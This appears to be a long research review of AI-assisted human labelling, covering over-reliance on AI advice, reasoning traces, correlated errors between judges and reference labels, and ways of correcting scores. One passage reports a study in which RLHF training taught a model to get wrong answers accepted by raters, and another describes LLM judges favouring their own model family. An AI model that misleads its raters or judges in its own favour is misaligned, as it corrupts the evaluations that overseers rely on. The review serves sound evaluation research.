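Relative AI reliance is the share of items on which a person switched to the right answer, among those where her first answer was wrong and the advice was right. Relative self-reliance is the share on which she kept her first answer, among those where it was right and the advice was wrong. Someone who always follows advice scores 1 on the first measure and 0 on the second. A low score on the first means under-reliance, and a low score on the second means over-reliance. The measures leave out items on which the first answer and the advice agree because, as *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) points out, nobody can tell whether the person relied on the AI or on her own judgment.

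These measures help to explain the results of a review that Recchia and colleagues cite. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled more than 300 comparisons from 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI scored 0.23 standard deviations below whichever of the two did better alone (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39). The combination beat both when people were more accurate than the AI, and did worse than the AI alone when the AI was more accurate. *AutoAnalysis* (2026), an update in which AI agents did most of the searching and data extraction, puts the average shortfall at 0.35 standard deviations.

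Even with an AI's help, a rater will find it hard to beat the AI if it is more accurate than she is. Suppose the AI labels 90% of yes-or-no items correctly and the rater 75%, and their errors are independent. On 1,000 items they disagree about 300 times, and the AI is right in 225 of those cases and the rater in 75. If she keeps her answer in 60% of the 75, she corrects 45 of the AI's mistakes and gives up 30 right answers. She then does better than the AI alone only if she rejects its advice on fewer than 45 of the 225 items where it is right, or 20%. To do better than she would unaided, she only has to accept its advice on more than 30 of those 225. Assisted labels can therefore be much better than unaided ones and still worse than the AI's own.

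### The cost of checking

Raters can accept a verdict in a second, but checking it may take several minutes. *AI Watchdog* (2026) summarises five experiments with 731 people in which explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the AI's answer took less effort than solving the task independently. This supports using critiques that point to a specific line, and suggests a long argument about an obscure subject will do little to reduce over-reliance.

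People who rely too much on a model also tend to read less. In Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, 77 people used a chatbot to solve quizzes, summarise an article and plan a trip. The researchers had inserted false information into the chatbot's answers. Participants who repeated more of it in their own work tended to skip the task description and paste whole sections without editing them. Some hesitated and asked the chatbot a follow-up question, then accepted the false information anyway. These are correlations among ordinary users, mostly students, but a developer could check a labelling tool's logs for similar signs, such as a label given before the rater could have read the output.

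Higher rewards for accuracy can make checking more worthwhile, and *Is That Clear?* (2026) cites research in which they reduced over-reliance. But a bonus did not reduce over-reliance among Jain and colleagues' raters when they could see the AI's reasoning and verdicts.

### Explanations, sources and contradictions

Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, tested how explanations and sources affect people's answers. Their 308 online participants each answered eight factual questions with two options, using responses from a fictional model called Theta that the researchers had prepared with ChatGPT and the search engine Perplexity. Half of Theta's answers were wrong, half came with an explanation and half came with three source links, and each participant saw every combination once. Participants could open the links but not search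 for themselves.

| Participants' accuracy | Theta right | Theta wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 21.8% |
| Answer and explanation | 78.2% | 17.2% |
| Answer and sources | 73.4% | 31.8% |
| Answer, explanation and sources | 79.9% | 23.1% |

Participants' accuracy was very low when Theta was wrong, partly because the researchers had chosen questions that fewer than half of the people in a pilot test got right. The wrong answer was often the one people would have guessed. When Theta gave no explanation or sources, participants agreed with its wrong answers more often than with its right ones (78.2% against 67.2%).

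Explanations made people agree more with both right and wrong answers. Participants could not tell a good justification from a bad one. When they saw an explanation without sources, they rated the justification 5.52 out of 7 for right answers and 5.51 for wrong ones. They seem to have treated a fluent, detailed explanation as a sign that the model knew the answer.

Sources raised accuracy whether Theta was right or wrong. Adding an explanation to the sources raised accuracy by a further 6.5 points when Theta was right but lowered it by 8.7 points when Theta was wrong. By the break-even formula, the explanation is worth adding only if the model is right on more than about 57% of questions. A current model would easily exceed that on ordinary factual questions, but it might not on questions that a developer sends to people because the model has low confidence.

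Of the 308 participants, 189 never opened a link to a source. When Theta was wrong, people who opened a source were right only 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for people who ignored the links. More careful people may have been more likely to click, which would exaggerate the apparent benefit of opening a source. Some participants said that links made a response more credible, so an unopened link can add to over-reliance. Showing quotations on the same screen, as Jain and colleagues did, avoids the need to click.

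Visible contradictions also made people more suspicious. When asked whether more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, Theta wrongly answered yes, then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. Participants followed 69.7% of wrong answers when the explanation was contradictory and 83.3% when it was consistent. The contradictions arose naturally in only three of the twelve wrong explanations, so those three questions may have been easier to get right.

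Other experiments also give little reason to expect explanations to help people reject wrong advice. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), people overrode wrong advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), people accepted more right advice when explanations included examples than when they were based on features of the case. But when the advice was wrong, people who saw examples gave up their own right answers more often than people who saw no explanation. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, people who used the AI's explanations in their decisions reported relying on the AI more, while those who used the underlying evidence reported relying on it less. These are correlations, so they don't establish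 cause and effect.

### False trust in reasoning traces

Many newer models write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer, and a developer might show this trace to raters. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, tested whether traces help people who can't check the answer themselves. They recruited high-school graduates and gave them problems from the entrance exam for India's leading engineering colleges. Each person judged whether eight answers from the model DeepSeek R1 were correct and earned 25 cents for each right judgment. Four of the eight answers were wrong. Each of the five groups had 25 people and saw a different kind of explanation.

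Palod and colleagues define false trust as the share of the answers a person accepts that are actually wrong.

| What the participant saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | False trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% | 47.3% |
| Reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 41.9% |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 43.6% |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 43.9% |
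| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 40.9% |

The paper's figures only partly support its conclusion that traces and one-sided arguments persuade people whether or not the answer is right, and that only two-sided arguments help them tell right answers from wrong ones. False trust was highest among people who saw no explanation. People who saw summaries also accepted more right answers and fewer wrong ones than people who saw only the answer. The one-sided argument was the only explanation that increased acceptance of wrong answers, and it did so by less than 4 points.

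The differences are also small for groups of this size. Each percentage for accepted answers comes from about 100 judgments, and the main text reports no significance tests. The largest drop in acceptance of wrong answers, from 54.2% to 46.9%, would occur by chance about three times in ten even if the judgments were independent. The evidence that traces and one-sided arguments led people to accept more right answers is somewhat stronger. No group judged more than 60.4% of answers correctly, and guessing would give 50%.

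False trust also depends heavily on how often the model is right. If the model were right 90% of the time and participants accepted right answers and wrong answers at the same rates as in the study, false trust would be about 8% with a one-sided argument and 9% with the answer alone. A developer therefore can't use the figures of 40% or more to estimate how many errors raters would accept from a more accurate model.

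The participants' ratings suggest that feeling helped is a poor sign of judging more accurately. When people said that a reasoning trace had helped them understand how the model reached its answer, they accepted 86.7% of answers and judged 55.8% correctly. When they said it had not helped, they accepted 35.6% and judged 66.7% correctly. People may have found the traces least helpful on problems where the model was wrong, so the ratings don't prove that the feeling of understanding caused the mistakes. But a developer who chose a form of help because raters liked it could easily choose one that misleads them.

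### Answering before seeing the verdict

The order in which people see information also matters. *First Impressions* (2026) studied people reading product reviews and an AI summary of them. The summary influenced their opinions most when they saw it first, and often had no effect when they had already read the reviews. A rater who sees a verdict before reading the output may likewise start from the verdict and look for reasons to agree with it.

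An obvious remedy is to make the rater answer first. She reads the output, gives a label and says how confident she is. The labelling tool then shows her the assistant's evidence, followed by its verdict if the tool shows one, and she can change her label. This procedure also records an unaided label for every item. If the ground truth is known for some items, the developer can use them to calculate both of Schemmer and colleagues' measures and find out whether the help is improving the labels.

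Answering first is one of several designs called cognitive forcing functions, which interrupt people before they can accept an AI's advice. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos found that such designs reduced over-reliance significantly more than showing explanations did. But people tended to prefer the designs they performed worse with, and those who enjoy effortful thinking benefited most. However, *AI Watchdog* cites a study of 373 people judging the risk of violence by psychiatric patients, in which three forcing designs did not reduce the influence of the AI's recommendations.

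People also readily abandon their first answers. In *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, Bo, Wan and Anderson (2025) had about 400 people answer difficult questions before and after seeing advice from GPT-4o. On logic questions from the US law-school admission test, participants who saw ordinary advice kept their first answer only 44% of the time when the advice was different and wrong. That figure includes cases where the first answer was also wrong, so some of the switches did no harm. Everyone answered before seeing the advice, so the experiment does not show how much worse they would have done without answering first.

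Committing to an answer first may also make people stick to their own mistakes. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) examined 206 cases in which a participant's first answer differed from the AI's. People adopted the AI's answer 81.8% of the time when they were least confident in their own and 35.9% of the time when they were most confident. The pattern held after the researchers accounted for who was right. Relying on confidence this way is sensible if more confident people are more often right, but a rater who is confident in a false belief would reject the correction. The analysis was exploratory and covered only 27 people.

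Another forcing design asks people to question the AI's work after they have formed a first opinion. In an experiment by Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026), 214 people reviewed AI-written plans and drafts for five writing tasks, three of which contained a planted error. After rating how ready each draft was, some participants had to identify an assumption behind the plan, some had to consider what would happen if a key step failed, and some did both. According to the abstract, the question about assumptions reduced over-reliance most effectively. It led to less over-reliance than the what-if question, but after correction for multiple comparisons, neither question nor the combination differed significantly from no question. In a statistical model that accounted for differences between people and tasks, the question about assumptions was associated with lower accuracy than no question (odds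 ratio 0.45, p = 0.002), although that group had the highest raw accuracy. The experiment therefore gives no clear reason to add such questions to a labelling tool.

### Warnings, confidence and training

Bo and colleagues compared three changes to the advice. One added a reminder to verify the information. Another highlighted words the model was less certain of when it generated them. The third removed the final answer and left only the reasoning, so people had to work out what the model was recommending. The table gives the results for the law-school questions, excluding cases where the first answer and the advice agreed.

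| Form of advice | Right advice followed | Wrong advice resisted |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary advice | 66% | 44% |
| Reminder to verify | 71% | 56% |
| Uncertain words highlighted | 52% | 62% |
| Final answer removed | 58% | 63% |

Removing the answer and highlighting both made people resist significantly more wrong advice, but they also seem to have made people reject more right advice. The drops in acceptance of right advice (middle column) were not statistically significant, so their size is uncertain. If the measured drops are accurate, highlighting would produce more good decisions only if the advice were right on fewer than 56% of disputed questions, and removing the answer only if it were right on fewer than about 70%. In the earlier example of a 90% accurate AI and a 75% accurate rater, the AI was right on 75% of disputed items, so either change would lead to fewer good decisions.

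The trade-off was clearer when participants estimated how many beans were in a jar. Removing the final number raised resistance to bad advice from 15% to 43% but lowered the use of good advice from 91% to 67%, counting any movement towards the advice as following it. Both changes were significant.

Only the reminder improved the balance between following right and wrong advice, and it did so only on the law-school questions (p = 0.04), not on the jars. Because the study tested three changes to the advice on two tasks, one result of that strength could be due to chance. Bo and colleagues also expect people to start ignoring a reminder that never changes. Their participants saw it four times, while a rater might see it hundreds of times a week.

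Showing the model's confidence has a more basic limitation, because a rater who knows to be careful with a group of items on which the model is right 60% of the time still doesn't know which of those items are wrong. Palod and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which, for this reason, confidence scores made people's trust more appropriate without making their decisions more accurate. *Is That Clear?* cites evidence that people rely less on a model's answer when it includes a phrase such as "I'm not sure". This improves labels only if the model uses such phrases mainly when it is wrong. A developer can probably make better use of confidence scores by using them to decide which items to send to people, as Jain and colleagues did, than by showing the scores to raters.

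Most of these experiments studied ordinary users, who answered a handful of questions for a small payment and did not expect to do the task again. Palod and colleagues asked participants to judge whether a model's answer was correct, which is close to what raters do, but the participants could not look anything up. Professional raters have more practice and may be more sceptical, but they also work through long queues, which gives them more reason to accept a plausible verdict.

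Training might prepare raters for wrong help, but none of these experiments tried it. With practice, Jain and colleagues' raters became better at checking facts, but they still did worse when they saw the AI's full output. More targeted training would include wrong verdicts on items with known answers and show raters afterwards which ones had misled them. A developer could test this by giving the feedback to a random half of the raters and then comparing how often each half accepts right and wrong verdicts on new items.

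## How errors in the reference labels distort a judge's score

When a rater accepts incorrect help from the AI assistant, her mistake becomes part of the reference standard, and a judge that gets that item right is marked wrong. More accurate labels normally give judges more accurate scores. But if the assistant and one of the judges make the same mistakes, assisted labels can be more accurate than unaided ones and still lead to the wrong ranking of judges.

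### The agreement formula

Suppose each item has two possible labels, such as "accurate" and "inaccurate". A judge is right on a share *a* of the items, and the reference labels are right on a share *r*. The judge agrees with the reference when both are right and, because there are only two labels, also when both are wrong. If their errors are independent, both are right on a share *ar* of the items and both are wrong on a share (1 − *a*)(1 − *r*).

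If their errors are correlated, the share on which both are wrong grows by an amount *c*, the covariance of their errors. The share on which both are right also grows by *c*, because the same number of errors now covers fewer items. The expected agreement is therefore

ar + (1 − a)(1 − r) + 2c

A perfect judge has *a* = 1 and *c* = 0, so its score is *r*. If the labels are 80% accurate, it scores 80%, and a judge that scores clearly higher must share some of the labels' errors. Raw preference labels may be about that accurate. Feng and colleagues cite 66% agreement between raters in one well-known set of preference labels and 63% in another. If every pair of answers had a correct choice and the raters made independent errors at the same rate, 66% agreement would mean each rater was right about 78% of the time.

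Independent errors also shrink the differences between judges. Each extra point of accuracy adds only 2*r* − 1 points to the score, or 0.6 points when the labels are 80% accurate. A developer who knows *r* can undo this by calculating

a = (score − (1 − r)) / (2r − 1)

but only if the errors really are independent. Without that assumption, all she knows is that the score differs from the judge's accuracy by at most the share of wrong labels. Jain and colleagues' judge agreed with the golden labels on 87.7% of sentences. If 5% of those labels were wrong, the judge's accuracy would be 91.9% with independent errors, but it could be anywhere from 82.7% to 92.7%.

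### A better reference that ranks judges wrongly

In an invented example, judge A is 85% accurate and judge B is 92% accurate. A developer scores both against unaided labels and then against assisted labels. The assistant is built on the same model as A, and A makes every mistake that the assisted labels contain. B's errors are independent of both sets of labels.

| Reference labels | Score of judge A (85% accurate) | Score of judge B (92% accurate) |
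|---|---|---|
| Unaided, 80% accurate | 71.0% | 75.2% |
| Assisted, 90% accurate | 95.0% | 83.6% |

The unaided labels make the judges' scores far too low but rank the judges correctly. The assisted labels contain half as many errors and put A more than 11 points ahead.

Of 1,000 assisted labels, 100 are wrong. Judge A is wrong on 150 items, including all of those 100, so it loses points on only 50. Judge B is wrong on 80 items, and the label is also wrong on 8 of these. B loses points for its other 72 mistakes and for the 92 items where it is right and the label is wrong.

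A overtakes B once it shares more than 43 of the labels' 100 errors. By chance alone, it would share 15. The threshold of 43 corresponds to a correlation of about 0.26 between A's errors and the labels' errors, where 0 means the errors are independent and 1 means they occur on exactly the same items.

In simulations of medical tests, *A general framework for comparative Bayesian meta-analysis of diagnostic studies* similarly found that an imperfect reference strongly biased the difference between two tests only when one test's errors were strongly correlated with the reference's and the other's were not. If two judges share the assistant's errors to the same degree, their scores will be too high, but their ranking is more likely to be right.

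### How an assistant's mistakes reach the labels

In Jain and colleagues' strawberry example, the model reasoned from only one of two conflicting figures. If the other figure had been correct, a rater who trusted the reasoning would have given the wrong label. A judge built on the same model would probably have made the same mistake, and the developer would have counted its verdict as correct.

Jain and colleagues used one model as both judge and assistant, so their results show how large this effect can be. The AI was right on 60.5% of the 280 difficult sentences when measured against the golden labels. One can calculate what it would have scored against individual raters' labels from the raters' accuracy on the sentences the AI got right and on those it got wrong.

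| What the raters saw | Accuracy of their labels | AI's score against their labels | Correlation of errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| No assistance | 67.3% | 58% | 0.10 |
| Search results and quotations | 73.3% | 62% | 0.17 |
| Everything except confidence | 69.8% | 74% | 0.44 |

Labels from raters who saw the AI's reasoning and verdicts were slightly more accurate than unaided labels, but they would have overstated the AI's accuracy by about 13 points. Labels from raters who saw quotations would have misstated it by about 2 points, no more than the unaided labels. These figures come from single ratings of difficult sentences, so the distortion would probably be smaller across the whole set. The correlation of 0.44 is still well above the 0.26 that reversed the order of the two judges in the invented example.

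### How often different models share errors

Using a different model as the assistant should reduce the problem but may not remove it. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg et al., 2025) compared 71 models on about 14,000 multiple-choice exam questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. More accurate models shared more of their mistakes, even when they came from different companies. The paper also used one model's answers as the key for grading the others, which overrated models less accurate than the model that supplied the key, especially those from the same company, and underrated more accurate models.

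Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine judges from seven model families decide whether one sentence follows from another. The reference was the majority answer of 100 people per item. All nine judges were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, where independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.39. A standard formula for the number of independent votes that *k* correlated votes are worth gives

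k / (1 + (k − 1) × 0.39)

or about 2.2 for nine judges. The panel's majority vote was right on 72.0% of items and its best member on 71.8%, so a developer who asked several models for critiques might get much less protection from shared mistakes than their number suggests.

The correlation appears to be higher still among newer and more accurate judges. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on 400 pairs of answers from RewardBench, where the preferred answers are known. The judges were 91–93% accurate, and their errors had an average correlation of 0.56. Across the six leading models tested, errors were about as correlated between judges from different companies as among three judges from Google.

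But wrong reference labels could explain much of this result. Suppose 4% of the RewardBench labels are wrong, and each judge is actually right on 96% of pairs, with independent errors. Nearly all the judges would be marked wrong on each mislabelled pair. Each judge would appear 92% accurate, and the measured errors of any two would have a correlation of about 0.46. Hossain and colleagues found that randomly flipping up to 10% of the labels barely changed the correlation among ten weaker judges, but those judges made so many mistakes that a few more wrong labels would hardly affect it.

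In *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, Han and Kim (2026) compared three judges' choices with votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users pick the better of two answers. All three judges disagreed with the vote on 15.8% of comparisons, whereas the expected rate would have been 3.5% if their disagreements were independent. Han and Kim acknowledge that, with only one vote per comparison, they could not tell whether the judges shared a bias or the voter had made a poor choice.

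For a reference standard, the important correlation is between the judge's errors and the errors in the labels. It should usually be lower than the correlation between the judge's errors and the assistant's, because raters reject some of the assistant's mistakes. In Jain and colleagues' experiment, the correlation with errors in the labels was only 0.44, even when the judge and the assistant were the same model.

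### Judges that favour their own family

When a judge compares answers from several models, it may favour its own answers or those of related models. If the AI assistant has the same preference and raters partly adopt it, the judge's biased choices will match the labels more often, which will inflate its score.

*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) had models rank eight answers to each medical question. Judges ranked answers from their own model family 1.27 positions higher than other judges ranked the same answers. In *Can LLM Agents Resolve Service Failures?* (2026), which covered customer complaints, each of four judges favoured its own family most, though the effect was much smaller for GPT-5. *GAUGE* (2026) found that Claude Opus 4.8 favoured Claude agents by 0.75 points on a 7-point scale, relative to a GPT-5.5 judge, but the two judges still ranked the agents in nearly the same order.

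When judges rank a model family's answers differently, the difference does not show which judge is wrong, because the answers may deserve the higher rank. *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (Feng, Patel and colleagues, 2026) had an outside standard in the ratings of 149 physicians, who compared answers to questions in their own specialties. The physicians rated GPT-5.5 lowest of four systems on all five criteria. As a judge, GPT-5.5 strongly favoured its own answers, and its rankings had a slightly negative average correlation with the physicians' (−0.20). With only four systems to rank, a few swaps can change that figure a great deal. Physicians who rated the same pair of answers also agreed only about three-quarters of the time.

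Some judges do not favour models from their own family. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) found no family preference in any of three model families after subtracting human ratings of the same answers and the average rating from unrelated judges. In Han and Kim's study, Claude Haiku 4.5 rated other Anthropic models lower than human voters did, while GPT-6 Luna strongly favoured Anthropic's models over those from OpenAI, its own developer. A developer therefore can't assume that an assistant from another company is neutral.

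### Incorporation bias

Researchers who evaluate medical tests face the same problem when doctors use a test's result to make the diagnosis that serves as the reference. They call this incorporation bias, and it makes the test look more accurate than it is. *The methodological quality of three foundational law enforcement drug influence evaluation validation* gives the example of a study of whether a hand x-ray can predict which broken fingers will need surgery. The surgeons look at the x-ray when they decide whether to operate, so the x-ray partly determines the outcome it is supposed to predict.

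*Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* notes that a test's result often becomes part of the reference it is scored against when that reference rests on a clinician's judgment. A rater who has seen a judge's verdict is in the same position as that clinician. If the AI assisting the rater is a different model from the judge's family, the label doesn't include the judge's own verdict but may include a similar one.

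The FDA, which regulates medical tests in the US, defines a reference standard as one that does not consider the result of the test under evaluation (*Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests*, 2007). One way to follow this rule is to leave the test out of its own reference. In *Multicenter Comparison of Nucleic Acid Amplification Tests*, laboratories ran four tests for chlamydia and gonorrhoea on each sample and scored each test against the majority of the other three. Similarly, a developer with several judges could score each judge against labels that humans made with help from other models, excluding the judge's close relatives. This removes incorporation bias, but the assisting models may still share the judge's mistakes.

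If raters answer before they see any assistance, their first labels are also free of incorporation bias. A developer can then score each judge against both the first and final labels. If a judge's errors are independent of the errors in both sets, its score cannot rise by more than the labels' accuracy does. In the invented example, assistance makes the labels 10 points more accurate, but A's score rises by 24 points, which shows that A shares errors with the assisted labels. The developer needs some items with known answers to estimate how much the labels improved.

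### Re-checking only the disputed items

A developer who suspects that some labels are wrong may ask an expert to settle the cases in which the judge and the reference disagree. This seems efficient, since the expert doesn't spend time on items where the two agree. In medicine, this practice is called discrepant analysis.

Discrepant analysis became common in the 1990s, when new tests for chlamydia could detect infections that the older method, culturing the bacteria, had missed. Green, Black and Johnson describe how researchers retested samples that were positive on the new test but negative on the old one. If the retest was positive, they reclassified the patient as infected, and then they recalculated the new test's accuracy. Hadgu (1996), in *The discrepancy in discrepant analysis*, objected that the resulting estimates are too high, even if the retest is perfect.

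The reason is that nobody re-checks the items on which both sides are wrong. When the expert settles a dispute in the judge's favour, its score goes up, and when she settles it against the judge, the score stays the same. After a perfect re-check, the score equals the judge's accuracy plus the share of items on which it and the original label were both wrong. In the invented example, with each judge re-checked separately, the results are:

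| Judge and labels | Score before | Score after a perfect re-check | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, unaided labels | 71.0% | 88.0% | 85% |
| B, unaided labels | 75.2% | 93.6% | 92% |
| A, assisted labels | 95.0% | 95.0% | 85% |
| B, assisted labels | 83.6% | 92.8% | 92% |

With unaided labels, the re-check brings both scores much closer to the truth. This fits the claim Hadgu (1999) set out to rebut in *Discrepant analysis*, that discrepant analysis typically gives less biased estimates of specificity (the share of healthy people a test correctly clears) than culture alone. But with assisted labels, the expert finds that A was wrong in all 50 disputes and never sees the 100 errors A shares with the labels. A still ranks above B, although the expert made no mistakes.

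It would help if the expert settled every item on which either judge disagreed with the label, because B's disputes would expose 92 of the 100 wrong labels. A would then score 85.8% and B 92.8% against the corrected labels. Errors that all the judges share with the labels would still go unnoticed, and the correlations between models suggest there could be many of them.

The senior fact-checker's review for *NewsBench* and CriticGPT's re-check of "flawless" answers also covered only disputed items. Such reviews are good for finding wrong labels, but the score is misleading when a developer uses the corrected labels to evaluate the model that chose which items to review.

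Medical researchers sometimes make this mistake. *A 30-Min Nucleic Acid Amplification Point-of-Care Test for Genital Chlamydia trachomatis Infection* used discrepant analysis because time and money were short, and counted the new test's result as one of the three votes that settled each dispute. *Clinical Performance of a Fully Integrated Sample-to-Answer Multiplex PCR Respiratory Panel* avoided it by keeping the original classifications in its main analysis and describing the results of retesting disputed samples separately.

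### Correcting scores with a small verified sample

The FDA guidance recommends checking either a random subset of all items, or every item on which the test and the comparison method disagree plus a random sample of those on which they agree. Under the second design, an expert could check judge A's 50 disputes with the assisted labels and 100 of its 950 agreements. She would expect to find about 10 or 11 shared errors in that sample, which implies about 100 in all 950. The estimate of A's accuracy would fall from 95% to about 85%, with a standard error of roughly 3 points. The calculation has to weight disputes and agreements by their shares of the whole set, because disputes make up a third of the checked items but only 5% of the set.

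Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, develops the version with a random subset. An LLM rates every output, and people rate a random sample. The estimate of the average human rating is

average LLM rating of all outputs + average of (human rating − LLM rating) in the sample

The second term corrects the bias in the first. The correction works no matter how poor the LLM ratings are, because the researcher chose the sample at random.

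The same method can estimate a judge's accuracy from assisted labels. Each item gets an assisted score of 1 if the judge agrees with the assisted label, and a verified score of 1 if the judge agrees with the expert. For judge A, the average assisted score is 0.95 and the average correction is −0.10, which gives an accuracy of 0.85. For judge B, the average assisted score is 0.836 and the average correction is +0.084, which gives 0.92. These are expected values, and with 200 verified items each estimate would have a standard error of about 2 points.

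Cheap ratings reduce the number of human ratings needed only as far as they predict them. Kim measures this with *R*², the share of the variation in human ratings that the LLM ratings explain. Suppose a study without an LLM would need *n*\* human ratings for the precision it wants. With LLM ratings of *N* outputs, Kim's variance formula can be rearranged to show that it needs

n = N(1 − R²) / (N/n\* − R²)

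human ratings. If *n*\* is 200 and *R*² is 0.70, a study with 2,000 LLM ratings needs 65 human ratings. With 400 LLM ratings it needs about 93. However many outputs the LLM rates, the number cannot fall below *n*\*(1 − *R*²), which is 60 here.

In the invented example, the savings would be smaller. Agreement with the assisted labels explains about 30% of the variation in whether judge A is right and 34% for judge B, so they could replace at most about a third of the expert checks. For the unaided labels, the figures are 22% and 14%. The assisted labels would therefore save more expert time for both judges, even though they rank the judges in the wrong order before the correction. Kohli cites a proof by Dorner and colleagues that if a model judge supplies the unverified labels and is no more accurate than the model it evaluates, no correction method can reduce the number of verified labels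 needed by more than half.

Checking more items where the automated labels are unreliable can also save a little effort. Kim considers two groups of 500 outputs, with an *R*² of 0.8 in one and 0.3 in the other. The best design uses 94 human ratings, 33 in the first group and 61 in the second, while sampling both groups at the same rate would take about 101. The largest saving across the cases Kim tried was 12.9%.

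A researcher has to estimate *R*² from a pilot study, and if her estimate is too high, she will collect too few human ratings. Kim suggests planning with a deliberately low value. The method also treats the human ratings as correct. If the experts who verify the sample make mistakes, the correction carries those mistakes into the estimate. If they used the same assistant as the raters, they may repeat some of its errors, and the correction will leave those in the judge's score. They should therefore check the sample without the assistant's help and without seeing the judge's verdicts.

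## Whether assisted labels should replace raw preference labels

The case for replacing raw preference labels with assisted ones has three premises: unaided raters make systematic errors, which hiring more raters would not remove; AI help removes more errors than it adds; and the remaining errors do not favour any of the judges under test. If the third premise is false, more accurate labels can still rank judges wrongly, as they did with judges A and B. How well the premises hold depends on whether raters are judging factual claims, code, long answers on specialist subjects, or matters of taste and value.

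### Where unaided raters go wrong

Confident wording makes errors harder for raters to judge. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023) tested outputs that varied in assertiveness and complexity. "The tower opened in 1889" is more assertive than "I think the tower opened around 1889". Assertiveness distorted how raters marked errors, and raters also preferred the more assertive outputs. Their overall preference scores reflected many kinds of error but gave too little weight to factual mistakes and inconsistency. If confident wording biases most raters in the same direction, a majority vote will not correct for it.

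Training a model on people's approval can make its errors harder for raters to catch. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) compared a model before and after reinforcement learning from human feedback, using reading questions from QuALITY and programming problems from APPS because a program could check the answers to both. Raters recruited from universities and a freelancing site judged whether each output was correct. The paper reports that training raised approval more than correctness, and that on items both versions got wrong, raters accepted the answers more often after training. Raw preference labels may therefore be least reliable for judging models trained on such labels.

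More recent work shows how much raw preferences can depend on features other than correctness. In *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*, Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026) analysed choices between pairs of AI answers to scientific questions. In 169 choices by PhD-level annotators, an answer's chance of being chosen rose by 21.4 percentage points for each standard deviation of extra length. It rose by 11.7 points when the citations were spread over more sources, and fell by 6.5 points when there were more citations in total. In 12,249 choices by researchers, the two citation effects were only 1.8 and 3.5 points, and length had no significant effect.

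These are correlations, and the preferences behind them may be sensible. Annotators in the smaller set also penalised answers whose citations did not match the reference list, which can be a sign of an invented source. But we cannot tell from a raw preference label whether the rater opened a source or was impressed by the length. Hou and colleagues suggest giving annotators clear criteria for citations and tools that show the key passages of cited sources.

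On factual claims, raters' errors are partly systematic. Jain and colleagues collected about five unaided ratings per sentence in their first wave. If the raters' errors had been independent, a majority of five with the same individual accuracy would have been right on about 90% of sentences. The actual majority was right on at most 84.7%, so many raters must have been wrong about the same sentences.

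Unaided raters also made many errors on code in the CriticGPT study and on long research reports in the study of specialists. Neither study shows how many of these errors could have been removed by adding more raters. For matters of taste, it is not clear what would count as an error.

### Whether help removes more errors than it adds

The best evidence that AI assistance can improve labels comes from labeling factual claims, but only some kinds of assistance helped, and only for some raters. Quotations made new raters more accurate but did little for experienced ones, while the AI's verdicts and reasoning led both groups to repeat its mistakes.

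An assistant's objections may also need more checking than its approvals. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026) audits VeriScore, which automatically checks claims against web evidence. Two of the researchers labelled 300 claims without seeing VeriScore's labels. Where they agreed with each other, they confirmed 97% of its "supported" verdicts but only 65% of its "unsupported" ones. A rater who accepted every "unsupported" verdict would have wrongly rejected about a third of those claims. This may be partly because false claims are less common than true ones.

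There is little evidence that AI critiques help raters judge code more accurately. In the one direct test, critiques did not reliably help raters tell a correct program from an incorrect one, though the raters could not run the programs. Running a program is a better check than reading a critique of it, and a developer with a good test suite may not need a human rater.

Long specialist answers have produced the largest gain, from 60.8% to 90.9% in the experiment by Huang and colleagues, although the AI's evidence may account for only part of it. About a month later, the specialists labeled the ordinary statements again, with all the AI systems' verdicts and reasons in view, and gave the same label 92.7% of the time. The labels were therefore fairly stable, but the same AI argument could have persuaded the specialists to make the same mistake twice. They also agreed with 99.3% of the known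 answers after seeing how the researchers had constructed them. This is a useful check for mistakes in the answers, but it is less independent than asking people who had not seen the construction.

### Whether the remaining errors favour some judges

The third premise is the least tested. In the fact-checking experiment, raters who saw the judge's reasoning and verdicts shared its errors much more than raters who saw only search results and quotations. No comparable figures exist for code or specialist answers.

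A labelling procedure can give one judge an advantage. Amazon Science's *Ground truth is a process, not a dataset* explains the rule behind the specialists' reviews. When an AI fact-checker's verdict differs from a label, it submits evidence and a written argument. An auditor compares these with the reasons for the current label and, if the fact-checker's case is stronger, changes the label before anyone scores the fact-checker. Amazon's own system, DeepFact-Eval, reached 83.4% on the resulting benchmark, against 69.1% for an earlier research system.

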